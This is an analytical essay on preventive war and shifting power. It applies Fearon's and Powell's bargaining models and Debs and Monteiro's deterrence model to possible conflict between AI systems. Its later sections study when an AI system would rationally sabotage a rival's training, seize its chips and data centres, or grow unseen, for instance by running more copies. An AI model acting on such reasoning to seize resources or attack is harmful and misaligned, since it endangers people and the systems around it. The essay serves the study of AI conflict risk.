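# Forecasts of shifting power and preventive war between AI systems

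## Why rational rivals fight, and what a foreseen decline adds

A preventive war is a war that one side starts because it expects to be weaker later. The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 began this way. Writers on AI safety have asked whether the same motive could lead AI systems to attack humans or each other. An AI system here means an AI agent, or a group of agents with one set of goals, that can bargain and do damage on its own account. Such systems might forecast each other's growth much better than governments forecast the growth of their rivals. It is not obvious whether better forecasts would make attacks rarer or more common, and most of the relevant theory comes from political scientists writing about states.

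War between rational enemies is puzzling because fighting destroys things that both sides value. They could agree beforehand to the outcome a war would produce and avoid the damage, so there should be some deal that both prefer to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops them from reaching it. He leaves aside wars started by irrational leaders and those whose costs fall on people other than the ones who order them.

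Suppose two sides want a prize worth 100. The stronger side has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, the winner takes the whole prize, and fighting costs each side 10. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the stronger side and 40 − 10 = 30 to the weaker. Any division that gives the stronger side between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If the prize is worth 1, $p$ is side A's chance of winning, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the two sides' costs of war, the range for A's share runs from $p - c_A$ to $p + c_B$. Its width, $c_A + c_B$, is the bargaining surplus, the total the two sides save by not fighting (20 in the example). A side's power in this model is its chance of winning a war ($p$ for side A), which roughly determines the share it can insist on.

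The present division of the prize need not lead to war, even when one side would gain by fighting. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, work through the cases. Suppose the stronger side holds 80 and the weaker side holds 20 but would get 30 from war. The weaker side's threat to fight is credible, but the stronger side would rather give up 10, or slightly more, than fight, so the border moves peacefully. The two sides can never both prefer war to what they have, because their values for war (50 and 30) add up to less than the full 100. Even a side that is certain to lose has some leverage, since war would leave the winner with 10 less than the whole prize.

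All this assumes that the sides can divide the prize, but some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle make war rational, but he doubts that the nature of the prize is often the real obstacle. Most disputes cover several issues, and the sides can pay each other in money or goods, draw lots or take turns. He notes that Mafia families apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications* still list indivisible goods as a cause of war, alongside uncertainty and shifting power. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on conflict between artificial general intelligences (AGIs, AI systems with broadly human abilities), Clifton points out that the loser of a lottery has no reason to honour the result. Indivisible prizes are therefore a problem largely because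 the sides can't trust each other to keep their promises.

### Private information

Fearon concludes that rational sides fight for one of two main reasons. One is private information, meaning that one side knows something about its strength or willingness to fight that the other does not. Suppose the stronger side in the example has a secret weapon, so the weaker side puts its rival's chance of winning at 30 per cent instead of 60. The weaker side now expects 70 − 10 = 60 from war, while the stronger side still wants at least 50. Together they want at least 110 out of 100, so there is no bargaining range.

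Ignorance alone does not fully explain the war. Two rational sides with the same information should arrive at the same estimate of the odds, and both would gain by pooling what they know and dividing what they save by not fighting. Fearon argues that they don't do this because they have a motive to misrepresent. A side may get better terms by exaggerating its strength, and it may lose the advantage of its plans by revealing them. In 1904 Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not resolve this disagreement by talking, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan meant to win might have ruined the plan.

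Secrets about willingness to fight work in a similar way, even when both sides agree on who would win. Suppose war would cost the weaker side either 10 or 30, and only the weaker side knows which. If the stronger side demands 70, its rival will accept in either case. If it demands 90, its rival will accept only if war would cost it 30, and will otherwise fight a war worth 50 to the stronger side. If the stronger side thinks the high cost is more likely than not, it expects to gain more by demanding 90, and it knowingly accepts a risk of war that could be close to one half. The weaker side cannot help by saying its cost is low, because it would say so whether or not it was true. Costly acts such as mobilising troops are more convincing, but partly because they bring war closer.

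### The promise a rising side cannot make

In Fearon's other main explanation, war can break out even when neither side has secrets. Suppose both sides know that the stronger side's chance of winning will rise from 60 to 90 per cent next year. The weaker side's value for war will then fall from 30 to nothing (10 − 10), and its rival will be able to demand up to the whole prize. The rising side would promise today to keep leaving its rival 30, because it wants to avoid a war while that rival still has a 40 per cent chance of winning. But next year it will gain by breaking the promise, and no court or police force can enforce it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. If the expected decline is large enough relative to the losses from fighting (Fearon gives the exact inequality), the declining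 side does better by attacking now than by accepting anything the rising side can offer.

The declining side can have reason to fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears what Fearon calls "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. The United States did not expect Iraq to invade it, but control of much of the Gulf's oil would have given Iraq a great deal of leverage over the United States. The two sides in Fearon's model agree about their relative power, both now and later. He writes that preventive war happens "despite (and in fact partially because of)" this agreement, which is why good forecasts can be a problem.

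Levy's *Preventive War* sums up the logic as "better now than later" and lists more fears than Fearon does: shrinking leverage, escalating demands, and a later war on worse terms. Levy is more cautious about the historical record than Taylor was. He can think of no case in which the preventive motive was enough by itself to produce a war, and he points to declines that did not lead to war, such as Britain's relative to the United States at the end of the nineteenth century. In an earlier article, *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, he ties the strength of the motive to a state's estimates, nearly all of them forecasts, of how fast it will decline, how far behind it will end up, how probable a later war is, and its chance of victory.

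### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

People often confuse preventive attack with pre-emptive attack, which is made because the other side seems about to strike or because striking first gives an advantage. Fearon illustrates pre-emption with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the stronger side wins with a probability of 75 per cent if it strikes first and only 45 per cent if its rival does. To hold back, it now needs a share of at least 75 − 10 = 65. The weaker side, which would win 55 per cent of the time by striking first, needs at least 45. These shares again add up to 110, more than the 100 available, so no peaceful division will hold, even if neither side's strength changes over time.

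Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been that large. Europe's leaders in 1914 apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He thinks such advantages more likely shrink the bargaining range and worsen other causes of war.

The distinction between preventive and pre-emptive motives matters because a better forecast of growth affects the first directly but the second only indirectly. Writers on AI do not always observe it. Clifton calls an attack "preemptive" when a country strikes because its rival will soon be much more powerful, though such an attack is usually called preventive. The motives can also reinforce each other. Goldstein notes in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that a rising side that expects a preventive attack may decide to strike first.

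### Power-transition theory

Political scientists were arguing about shifting power well before Fearon. A. F. K. Organski set out power-transition theory in his textbook *World Politics* (1958). In this theory, international politics is a hierarchy, with one dominant state at the top and great powers below it as potential rivals. Major war becomes likely when a great power dissatisfied with the existing order catches up with the dominant state. Later writers kept this outline but refined how power is measured. *Power Transitions* (2000), by Ronald Tammen and colleagues, divides power into population, productivity and political capacity (a state's coherence and stability), according to a University of Hawaii summary.

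In the usual version, the challenger starts the war, which is awkward because a side that is still growing would seem to do better by waiting. Preventive logic gives the motive to the declining side, and Levy finds that logic at the centre of rival theories by Robert Gilpin and Dale Copeland. The dispute continues. DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, judged the research programme healthy on the whole but saw signs of degeneration in its treatment of when these wars start, who initiates them and by what mechanism.

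Kim and Morrow, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), raise a deeper objection. A rising state should press for changes as soon as it expects to gain from them, and if everyone anticipates the shift, the others should grant those changes along the way. Grievances would then never build up enough to cause a great war. They also see nothing special about overtaking a rival, because a predictable rise to 70 per cent of the rival's capabilities should affect demands in the same way as a rise to 130 per cent. On their account, transitions cause small wars, and the original parties do not foresee that other powers will join in and turn them into big ones.

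The evidence for any of this is contested. Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, compiled data on wars since 1648 and found no support for power-transition theory or for rationalist theories generally. He argues that rising and dominant powers have fought far more often over standing than over security or material interest. If he is right, the bargaining model poorly describes the states it was meant for. It might fit AI systems better if they care more about outcomes than standing, but that is an assumption about how people will build and train them.

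### War and power between AI systems

Goldstein applies Fearon's model to conflict between AI and humanity, and much of his set-up also applies to conflict between AI systems. He considers systems that have conflicting goals, can anticipate other agents' decisions, and have roughly human-level power. (If one side is vastly stronger, it loses almost nothing by fighting, and there is little left to model.) Each party could be a single agent, a swarm of identical copies, or a group of different agents organized like a corporation or government.

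He counts as war any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict that the parties fight to achieve a goal, and he expects the main engagements to be digital, over crucial information or control of large parts of the internet. Between two AI systems, this could mean sabotaging a rival's training, seizing the chips and data centres it runs on, or disabling it altogether. Such acts count as war in the model because they use up or destroy resources and decide who gets the prize. If one system could take another's computing resources with almost no such losses, the bargaining surplus would shrink towards zero, and even a small shift in power might be hard to bargain over.

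An attack could also be limited. Levy discusses Israel's strikes on an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007, which were meant to stop a rival from crossing a threshold. Whether to launch such a strike depends on the likely response, how much it would set the rival back, and how soon the rival could rebuild. Rebuilding could be a serious problem for an AI attacker, since a rival with backups elsewhere might be running again quickly.

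Power would still be the chance of winning, but its sources would differ. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow with computing power and data, at rates that researchers have measured over many orders of magnitude (the "scaling laws"). He also expects sudden jumps in particular abilities, and a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems. Some of these sources of growth are probably easier to foresee than others. A rival might count chips on order years ahead and still miss a sudden gain from a new training method. Levy's complaint that formal models treat power as a single quantity therefore applies here too, because two systems could agree on how much hardware each will have but disagree about what it will let them do.

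Measuring present strength is a separate problem. Goldstein thinks AI capabilities are unusually hard to measure, partly because no benchmark score translates into odds of victory. Clifton is more hopeful about dealings between AGIs. He thinks they could copy themselves and let a counterpart inspect the copies, or let the copies inspect each other and report only what a bargain requires. But he warns that early systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can do either.

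### The question in exact form

Suppose two AI systems know each other's present strength and willingness to fight, so private information about the present cannot cause a war. Let $p_1$ be one side's chance of winning now and $p_2$ its chance later, so that the power shift is $\Delta = p_2 - p_1$. Suppose also that both sides' predictions of $p_2$ improve, either by becoming more accurate or by gaining a longer horizon (how far ahead they reach), while the prize, the costs of fighting and the opportunities for growth stay the same. Does the risk of attack fall or rise?

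One view is that foreseeing a shift in power raises the risk of war, because the declining side attacks earlier, while it can still win. Another is that the risk falls, because a side that knows its rival will see a build-up coming, and may attack to stop it, has reason not to begin one. A third view is that the risk falls because agents who foresee a shift can negotiate a settlement before it happens.

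## The view that foresight brings the attack forward

The argument that better forecasts make attacks more likely comes from models of complete information, in which each side knows the other's strength, aims and likely losses in a war, and both know how their strength will change. The models show how large a shift in power must be before the rising side's inability to make a credible promise of restraint leads to war.

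### The repeated game

In Fearon's model, the two sides divide a prize worth 1 in each of infinitely many periods. Every period begins with the rising side demanding a share $x$, and the declining side either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole prize in that period and in every later one. A payoff next period is worth $\delta$ times as much as the same payoff now, where the discount factor $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. A prize of 1 in every period is therefore worth $1/(1-\delta)$ today, which is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$ when $\delta = 0.9$.

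The rising side would win a war with probability $p_1$ in the first period and with a higher probability, $p_2$, in every later period. War imposes a one-time loss of $c$ on the declining side.

It is easiest to start with the second period. Power has stopped changing by then, so the sides have no further reason to fight, and the rising side can demand as much as its rival will put up with. Fighting would give the declining side $(1-p_2)/(1-\delta) - c$. Accepting the same demand in every period would give it $(1-x)/(1-\delta)$. These are equal when

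$$x = p_2 + c(1-\delta),$$

so this is what the rising side demands from then on.

Now go back to the first period. If the declining side attacks at once, it gets

$$\frac{1-p_1}{1-\delta} - c.$$

If it waits, the best it can hope for is that its rival hands over the entire prize this period and makes the higher demand in every later one. That is worth

$$1 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\Big[1 - p_2 - c(1-\delta)\Big].$$

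Attacking pays if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by $1-\delta$ and cancelling gives Fearon's condition:

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c(1-\delta)^2.$$

Suppose $\delta$ is 0.9, the rising side's chance of winning increases from 0.3 to 0.7, and war reduces the declining side's payoff by 2, a fifth of the prize's total value over time. The left side of the condition is then 0.33 and the right side is 0.02. An immediate attack is worth 7 − 2 = 5 to the declining side, while waiting is worth at most 1.9.

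The condition is easy to meet. A rise from 0.3 to 0.4 would be enough, even if the declining side lost 4 instead of 2 by fighting. The rising side makes all the demands, so it can always leave its rival with only what war would give. Greater losses from war make attacking less attractive, but they also let the rising side demand more later. The two effects nearly cancel because the declining side would lose most of that amount to later demands even if there were no war.

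The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when rivals disagree about their relative power, and Fearon offers preventive war as a case where that argument is misleading. If the declining side wrongly believed its rival would stay at 0.3, it would see no reason to attack. It attacks because it correctly foresees a peace in which it keeps only a tenth of the prize.

The declining side has a commitment problem too. If it could commit now to fighting next period rather than accepting worse terms, its rival could not demand more, and the declining side would have no need to attack first. But both sides know that when the next period comes, it would gain nothing by fighting.

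### When the shift exceeds the surplus

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* finds the same mechanism behind a wide range of conflicts, including coups and long civil wars. In each, two sides are dividing a stream of benefits and can't commit to future divisions. Either side can use force to lock in an expected share, but this destroys part of the stream. The amount each side can lock in changes over time.

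Write $M_R(t)$ and $M_D(t)$ for what the rising and declining sides can get by force at time $t$, and $B = 1/(1-\delta)$ for the value of the whole stream. To prevent an attack, the rising side must offer its rival at least $M_D(t)$. It can hand over all of the present period's prize, worth 1. It can't credibly promise to leave itself less than $M_R(t+1)$ from the next period on, because it could always get that much by fighting. The most it can offer is therefore $1 + \delta[B - M_R(t+1)]$. If this is less than $M_D(t)$, the declining side attacks. Rearranging gives Powell's inefficiency condition:

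$$\delta M_R(t+1) - M_R(t) > B - [M_R(t) + M_D(t)].$$

The left-hand side is how much the rising side's power grows from one period to the next, and the right-hand side is the bargaining surplus. War is certain if the growth in a single period is larger than the surplus.

In his version of preventive war, Powell makes two changes to Fearon's game. War permanently destroys a fraction $d$ of the prize instead of costing a fixed sum, and the declining side makes the offers. Let $p$ be the rising side's chance of winning now and $p + \Delta$ its chance after the shift. Suppose both sides are very patient ($\delta$ is close to 1), so that a single period hardly matters. Attacking now gives the declining side $(1-p)(1-d)$ per period. If it waits, it must give its rival $(p+\Delta)(1-d)$ and keeps the rest. Attacking is better if

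$$\Delta(1-d) > d.$$

The rising side's starting strength has dropped out, and only the size of the shift and the destructiveness of war remain.

If $p = 0.3$ and $d = 0.2$, an immediate attack is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 per period to the declining side, and the threshold is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

| Shift in power (Δ) | Rising side's later chance of winning | Share the rising side can then insist on | Share left to the declining side | Value of attacking now | Declining side's choice |
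|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.56 | waits |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 | indifferent |
| 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.56 | attacks |

Even with the shift of 0.4, both sides would prefer some deals to war. If the rising side took 0.35 in every period, it would do better than the 0.24 it could expect from a war today, and the declining side would get 0.65 instead of 0.56. But next period the rising side could get 0.56 by fighting, so it would no longer accept 0.35.

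Compensating the declining side in advance doesn't solve the problem, because the rising side can't hand over more than it has. With $\delta = 0.9$, an attack is worth 5.6 in total to the declining side, while waiting is worth at most 4.96, even if that side receives the whole first-period prize. Powell notes in a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, that loans or help from outsiders would ease this constraint. A side that could borrow against its future strength could hand over more today. He also finds that war is more likely in lean periods, when there is less to hand over.

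With a shift of 0.4, the declining side attacks only if it is patient enough, with $\delta$ above about 0.79. If it is less patient, having the whole prize for one period is enough to satisfy it. For AI systems, a period could be short, perhaps the weeks or months between one generation of models and the next, and a system with long-term goals would probably discount the future very little over that time.

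The threshold also depends on which side has more bargaining power. If the rising side made the offers in the running example, even a shift of 0.1 would lead to war between very patient sides. The declining side would be left with 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, less than the 0.56 it could get by attacking now. Powell finds a similar pattern in a related model and explains that bargaining power helps protect a side against adverse shifts. For very patient sides, a shift above 0.25 makes war certain whichever side makes the offers. If the shift is smaller, a declining side with little bargaining power may still attack.

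The more destructive a war would be, the larger the shift in power needed to provoke it. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War? (2021)*, which adds trade barriers to the standard model, restates the result that peace survives a large shift only if war would harm the declining side enough. The barriers may also weaken that side's motive to attack, because they shrink the prize. If war destroyed 40 per cent of the prize in the running example, the shift would have to exceed 0.67 to provoke an attack. If an AI system could seize its rival's computers and lose only 5 per cent of their value, a shift of just over 0.05 would be enough.

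### How far ahead the declining side looks

Suppose the rising side's chance of winning goes from 0.3 now to 0.5 next period and 0.7 the period after. A declining side that can see one period ahead expects a shift of 0.2, which is below the threshold for attacking, so it waits. A period later it again sees a shift of 0.2 and waits. It ends up with 0.44 per period, when it could have had 0.56 by attacking at the start. If it had seen two periods ahead, it would have expected a shift of 0.4 and attacked immediately. Its rival's growth is the same in both cases, so the war results from the longer forecast.

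A long forecast need not lead to an immediate attack, though. Suppose the rising side's chance stays at 0.3 for nine periods and jumps to 0.7 in the tenth. A declining side that knows this can collect its share of the prize for eight periods and attack in the ninth. But the rising side can work this out too, and if striking first brings a large enough advantage, it will do better to attack in the eighth. Its rival, expecting that, will do better to attack in the seventh. The same reasoning can bring the war forward to the first period, as long as the advantage of striking first is worth more than another period of peace. People rarely follow such reasoning to its end, but AI systems that predicted each other well might do so.

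### First strikes, concessions and the cost of defence

Powell shows that a first-strike advantage works like a shift in power, because a side that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first. Suppose attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by $f$ and being attacked first lowers it by $f$. Very patient sides will fight if $2f(1-d) > d$, so in the running example the difference between striking first and being attacked must exceed 0.25. The effects of the two causes add up. Expected growth of 0.15 and a first-strike difference of 0.15 are each too small to cause a war alone, but together they come to 0.30, which exceeds the threshold.

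A concession can also shift power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon reports that the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Computing power is likewise both something AI systems may compete for and a source of strength. Powell finds that such a dispute becomes dangerous when a single concession causes a sudden jump in power. If the side making the concession also makes the offers, the jump needed to ensure war between very patient sides is again $d/(1-d)$, or 0.25 in the running example.

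War can also be rational when power isn't shifting, if deterring an attack is expensive. Powell compares the damage from one war with the cost of deterring an attack for ever. If both sides are patient and must together spend more on defence in every period than a war would destroy, at least one of them will prefer to fight. With $d = 0.2$, this would happen if each had to spend 11 per cent of their combined resources on defence. President Eisenhower worried about such a burden in 1953, when the Soviet Union did not yet have a large nuclear force. He wrote that the United States might have to consider whether to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". He apparently believed that deterrence would work, but feared the cost of continuing it indefinitely. A reliable forecast that the burden would never end would have strengthened the motive to attack.

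### Why openness leaves the problem in place

Openness should help if private information is the only obstacle to a deal. Clifton notes that peaceful outcomes become possible once each side learns exactly how willing the other is to fight. In the running example, however, neither system has anything left to learn. Even if they could inspect each other's code, hardware and plans, the declining side would still get 0.56 by attacking and 0.44 by waiting. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI (2020)* illustrates the general point with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other although both would gain from cooperating. The players already know everything relevant, so better understanding or communication would not help them. The paper adds that peace between great powers may depend on avoiding abrupt shifts in power. A survey of bargaining and war by Sjöström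 (2024) also treats weak enforcement as a separate source of risk.

In the usual models of private information, a fully informed side always prefers to buy off its rival, however much it has to give up, because that avoids the waste of war. Powell finds this implication strange and doubts that it fits Britain's dealings with Germany in the 1930s.

British leaders were at first unsure what Hitler wanted, and war became more likely as they learned more about him. Shortly after Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, thought this might be the first step in an eastward expansion but wasn't convinced. Britain and France made growing concessions, which they hoped would satisfy Germany. When Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, Britain became increasingly confident that it would rather fight him than meet his demands. A few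 days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote of Hitler's plans to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

Hitler may have been the one who was misinformed. On 22 August he told his commanders that the West would probably not intervene. On 25 August he ordered the attack on Poland, then cancelled it within four hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. Powell accepts that Hitler would probably not have forced a crisis over Poland that spring if he had known that Britain would stand firm. But he thinks this explains when the war began better than why it happened. Hitler expected a showdown with Britain eventually and had an armaments programme due for completion in 1943 or 1944. In the summer of 1940, when he could see that Britain was standing firm, he attacked it. He had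 also made his own forecast in 1937, when he told a conference that Germany's relative strength would peak in 1943–45 and that he meant to solve its "problem of space" by then at the latest.

Powell acknowledges that his reading rests on a judgement about what would have happened if both sides had been fully informed. The case also differs from the one in Fearon's model, because Britain was learning about Hitler's aims, whereas an AI system with a better forecast of growth would learn about its rival's future strength. The 1930s are good evidence that more information can bring a war closer, but weaker evidence of what better growth forecasts would do.

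Long civil wars are another reason to doubt that secrets are always the main obstacle. Powell reports that about a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more. After a few years of fighting, the two sides usually understand each other's capabilities, tactics and resolve well, yet they keep fighting. Even so, he describes the focus on commitment as a research "bet" based on limited evidence.

### How common large enough shifts are

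*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War (2015)* is the most direct statistical test. Earlier tests were limited because the theory concerns what leaders expected, while most data record only how strong states were. This study uses a statistical model to predict each state's future power. As a state's predicted chance of winning a future war rises, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it, as the preventive argument implies. But the model's predictions stand in for the leaders' own, so the result doesn't show how many wars leaders with more accurate forecasts would have started.

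Powell is cautious about how often shifts in power are large enough to meet his condition, which seems to require a very big one. He admits that this may look suspicious. States choose how much to spend on arms, so a side whose economy falls behind can make up some of the difference by spending more. The strongest statistical support he finds comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose power are more likely to make their policies hard to reverse, for example by giving the governor a line-item veto. A few seats can transfer control of a legislature overnight, but only because a rule gives the majority its privileges. It is much less clear what could cause such sudden shifts where institutions are weak.

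AI systems might meet the condition more often than states do. A new training method could greatly improve one system before its rival could respond, and the rival might not be able to catch up by spending more. But it is unknown how much such an improvement would change the odds in a conflict, and a gain of 25 percentage points is large.

### What the argument assumes

The argument that foresight brings an attack forward depends on four premises:

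- Neither side can make a binding promise about the future.
- Neither side can stop the shift or share out the strength that it brings.
- The rising side will use its new leverage once it has it.
- An attack made now would work, in the sense that the winner could keep what it had won.

The view that visible build-ups deter war denies that the shift is unstoppable, since strength often comes from a decision to build it.

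The view that agents can bargain away a foreseen shift in power assumes that promises can bind or that strength can be shared. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising side would not reduce its expected future power. Fearon himself saw that a rising side may gain by giving away some sources of its new strength, and he interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to allow their rivals matching gains, which reduced the motive for preventive war.

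*Demonstrating Restraint (2026)* addresses the assumption that the rising side will use its leverage. It asks how the United States could reassure its adversaries if powerful AI gave it a decisive advantage. As this view predicts, reassurance looks hardest when adversaries are very confident that the United States will gain such an advantage and use it against them. It looks more promising when they have serious doubts, because modest measures might then keep their fears below the level at which they would attack.

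The last premise, that an attack would work, is hard to satisfy against a nuclear-armed state. Burdette and Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether the race for AGI could tempt states into war if the technology radically changed the balance of power. Fearon doubts that it would change the balance so abruptly, because a state that could still destroy some of an attacker's cities would remain dangerous to invade, however advanced the attacker's AI. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. In another chapter, Karl Mueller in effect replies that leaders act on what they believe, so even an unfounded fear of a rival's breakthrough could prompt an attack. Accurate forecasts would remove an unfounded fear but not a well-founded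 one, and two AI systems might have no equivalent of a nuclear deterrent to make an attack too dangerous.

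## The view that visible build-ups deter war

In Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war, the shift in power is exogenous, meaning that neither side chooses it or can stop it. Population growth and economic growth may shift power in roughly this way. A shift is endogenous when it results from a side's own decision, such as the decision to build a nuclear arsenal. If that side expects that growing stronger would provoke an attack, it can decide not to.

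Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, accept that a large and rapid exogenous shift in power can be enough to cause a preventive war. But in their model of the decision to build up, peace always holds if the other side is certain to see the investment, however large the shift would have been.

### When the deterrer sees everything

The model has a target, which may invest in its own strength, and a deterrer, which may attack to stop it. The target gives up $k$ to invest, and the new strength arrives one period later. Before then, the deterrer sees the investment with probability $p_s$ and decides whether to attack. If it does not attack, the target becomes stronger and can insist on a larger share from then on. Let $m$ be the value of that extra share, which the target gains and the deterrer loses (Debs and Monteiro call it the effect of militarization). The deterrer loses $c$ if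 it fights a preventive war.

Suppose first that the deterrer sees every investment, so $p_s = 1$. If $m$ is smaller than $c$, the deterrer would lose more by fighting than by giving way. The target builds if the extra share is worth $k$, the deterrer concedes that share, and there is no war. If $m$ is larger than $c$, the deterrer will attack any build-up. The target would lose $k$ and gain nothing by building, so it doesn't build, and again there is no war.

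In the running example from Powell's model, war destroyed a fifth of the prize, the rising side began with a 0.3 chance of winning, and a foreseen shift of 0.4 led the declining side to attack at once. If the rising side instead had to choose that shift openly, its build-up would bring a war from which it could expect 0.24 per period, the same as it gets in peace today. Building would therefore leave it worse off by $k$, so it would have no reason to make that shift. It could still safely raise its chance of winning by up to 0.25, the point at which its rival would start to prefer war.

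Deterrence may still fail when a build-up happens in steps. Like the declining side that could see only one period ahead, a deterrer might let two small increases pass and end up with a shift it would have fought to prevent. If it foresees the second step, it has reason to attack at the first, and a target that means to stop after one step may be unable to prove it. Visibility therefore prevents war most reliably when a build-up is a single project with an obvious end.

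### When it may miss something

Now suppose that the deterrer can miss an investment, though it never sees one that isn't there. If it attacks only what it sees, a target that invests pays $k$ for certain and gains $m$ with probability $1 - p_s$. The target therefore has no reason to build, and peace holds, if

$$(1 - p_s)\,m \le k.$$

If a build-up has an effect of 0.3, a preventive war lowers the deterrer's payoff by 0.2, and the investment lowers the investor's payoff by 0.05, deterrence requires the chance of escaping notice to be no more than 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17. The deterrer must therefore see a build-up at least 83 per cent of the time.

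The required detection rate changes a good deal with the numbers. If the effect were 0.6, the deterrer would need to see 92 per cent of build-ups, so it needs the best surveillance where it has most to lose. It also needs better surveillance when building is cheap. With the original effect and an investment cost of only 0.005, it would need to see 98 per cent. The condition assumes that a target loses only its wasted investment if attacked. This is true if the deterrer makes all the offers, because it then leaves the target no better off in peace than in war. If an attack also left the target 0.1 worse off, a detection rate of 63 per cent would be enough.

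Below the required rate, neither side can settle on always doing the same thing. If the target never built, the deterrer would have no reason to attack without evidence, so the target could gain by building secretly. If the target always built, the deterrer would attack even without evidence, so the target would gain nothing by building. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy, the target sometimes builds and the deterrer sometimes attacks without evidence. The deterrer is willing to attack without evidence once it thinks the chance of a hidden build-up is 0.2/0.3, or two-thirds. A single round of the game with these numbers has the following solution.

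| Chance of seeing a build-up ($p_s$) | Target builds | Deterrer attacks after seeing nothing | Any attack | Attack on a target that is not building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first, better observation does little to reduce the total number of attacks and mostly redirects them towards targets that really are building. The target even builds more often, because when a deterrer with good surveillance detects no build-up, it is more willing to believe there is none. Once the detection rate passes 83 per cent, building is no longer worthwhile and attacks disappear. Real rivals are unlikely to mix their strategies so exactly, and the sudden drop depends on the deterrer never having a false alarm. But there is no reason to assume that each improvement in surveillance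 reduces risk proportionately.

A low cost of war makes mistaken attacks more common. If a preventive war cost the deterrer 0.1 instead of 0.2, with a detection rate of one half, it would attack on less suspicion, and the chance of an attack on an innocent target would rise from 13 to 33 per cent. Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, a web post with the same title as Kim and Morrow's article, also concludes that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to be fought against states that are not arming.

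### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro apply their model to the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States suspected Iraq of developing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but American inspectors found no active programme after the invasion. In the model, attacking such a target can be rational. The United States could not rule out a hidden programme, and its likely losses against a much weaker state looked small enough to justify war on suspicion. This explains why strong states sometimes attack weak ones without conclusive evidence, even though the weak state has little to gain from provoking them.

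The theory fits the case, but so do other explanations. American leaders said publicly that they were sure Iraq had such weapons. If they believed this, they misread their evidence, and the war was less of a calculated gamble than the model implies. They also had aims unrelated to Iraq's future strength. The case supports a more modest claim fairly well: Iraq could not make itself safe just by not building such weapons, because the United States could not reliably tell whether it was building them.

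### How often a large shift is a choice

The theory matters more if large shifts in power usually result from decisions. Debs and Monteiro argue that most large, rapid shifts do, because they come from military investments. Economic growth seldom produces the sudden change that the commitment problem requires.

If they are right, the exogenous shifts in Fearon's model are rare, and large shifts are mostly build-ups that some state chose to begin. Fear of attack therefore does not stop every build-up. Some are presumably still too small to be worth a war, since a big increase in military resources may change the odds of victory by much less. Others may go unseen until it is too late to attack. The evidence that deterrence works would be build-ups that states forgo because they expect an attack, and these leave little trace in the historical record.

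### Which growth an AI system could forgo

For deterrence to work between AI systems, a system must be able to refrain from growing, and its rival must be able to tell whether it has done so. Detecting a decision to grow is a different skill from predicting growth. A system might correctly forecast, by extending a trend, that its rival will be much stronger in a year, without knowing whether the rival chose anything that would make it so. It would then have a reason to attack but would not have identified a decision to deter. Or it might notice a new data centre on the day construction starts but be unable to tell how much stronger its rival will become, and so whether the build-up is worth a war.

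The two skills can overlap. If one system could predict a rival's choices well enough to know that it was about to build, that would be as good as a very high $p_s$. But to be deterred, the rival would have to know that its plans were this easy to predict. A rival that puts the chance of detection at 70 per cent will build, even if the true figure is 95 per cent, and will then face an attack. The deterrer may not want to correct this mistake, because explaining how it detects a build-up could show the rival how to hide the next one.

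The likely sources of growth differ in both respects.

| Source of growth | Could the system forgo it? | What a rival could see |
|---|---|---|
| More chips and data centres | Yes, if it controls the spending | Construction and power use, usually well in advance |
| A large training run | Yes, if it controls the machines | Heavy use of a known site, but not what the run is for |
| Running more copies of itself | Yes | Little, if the machines are already busy |
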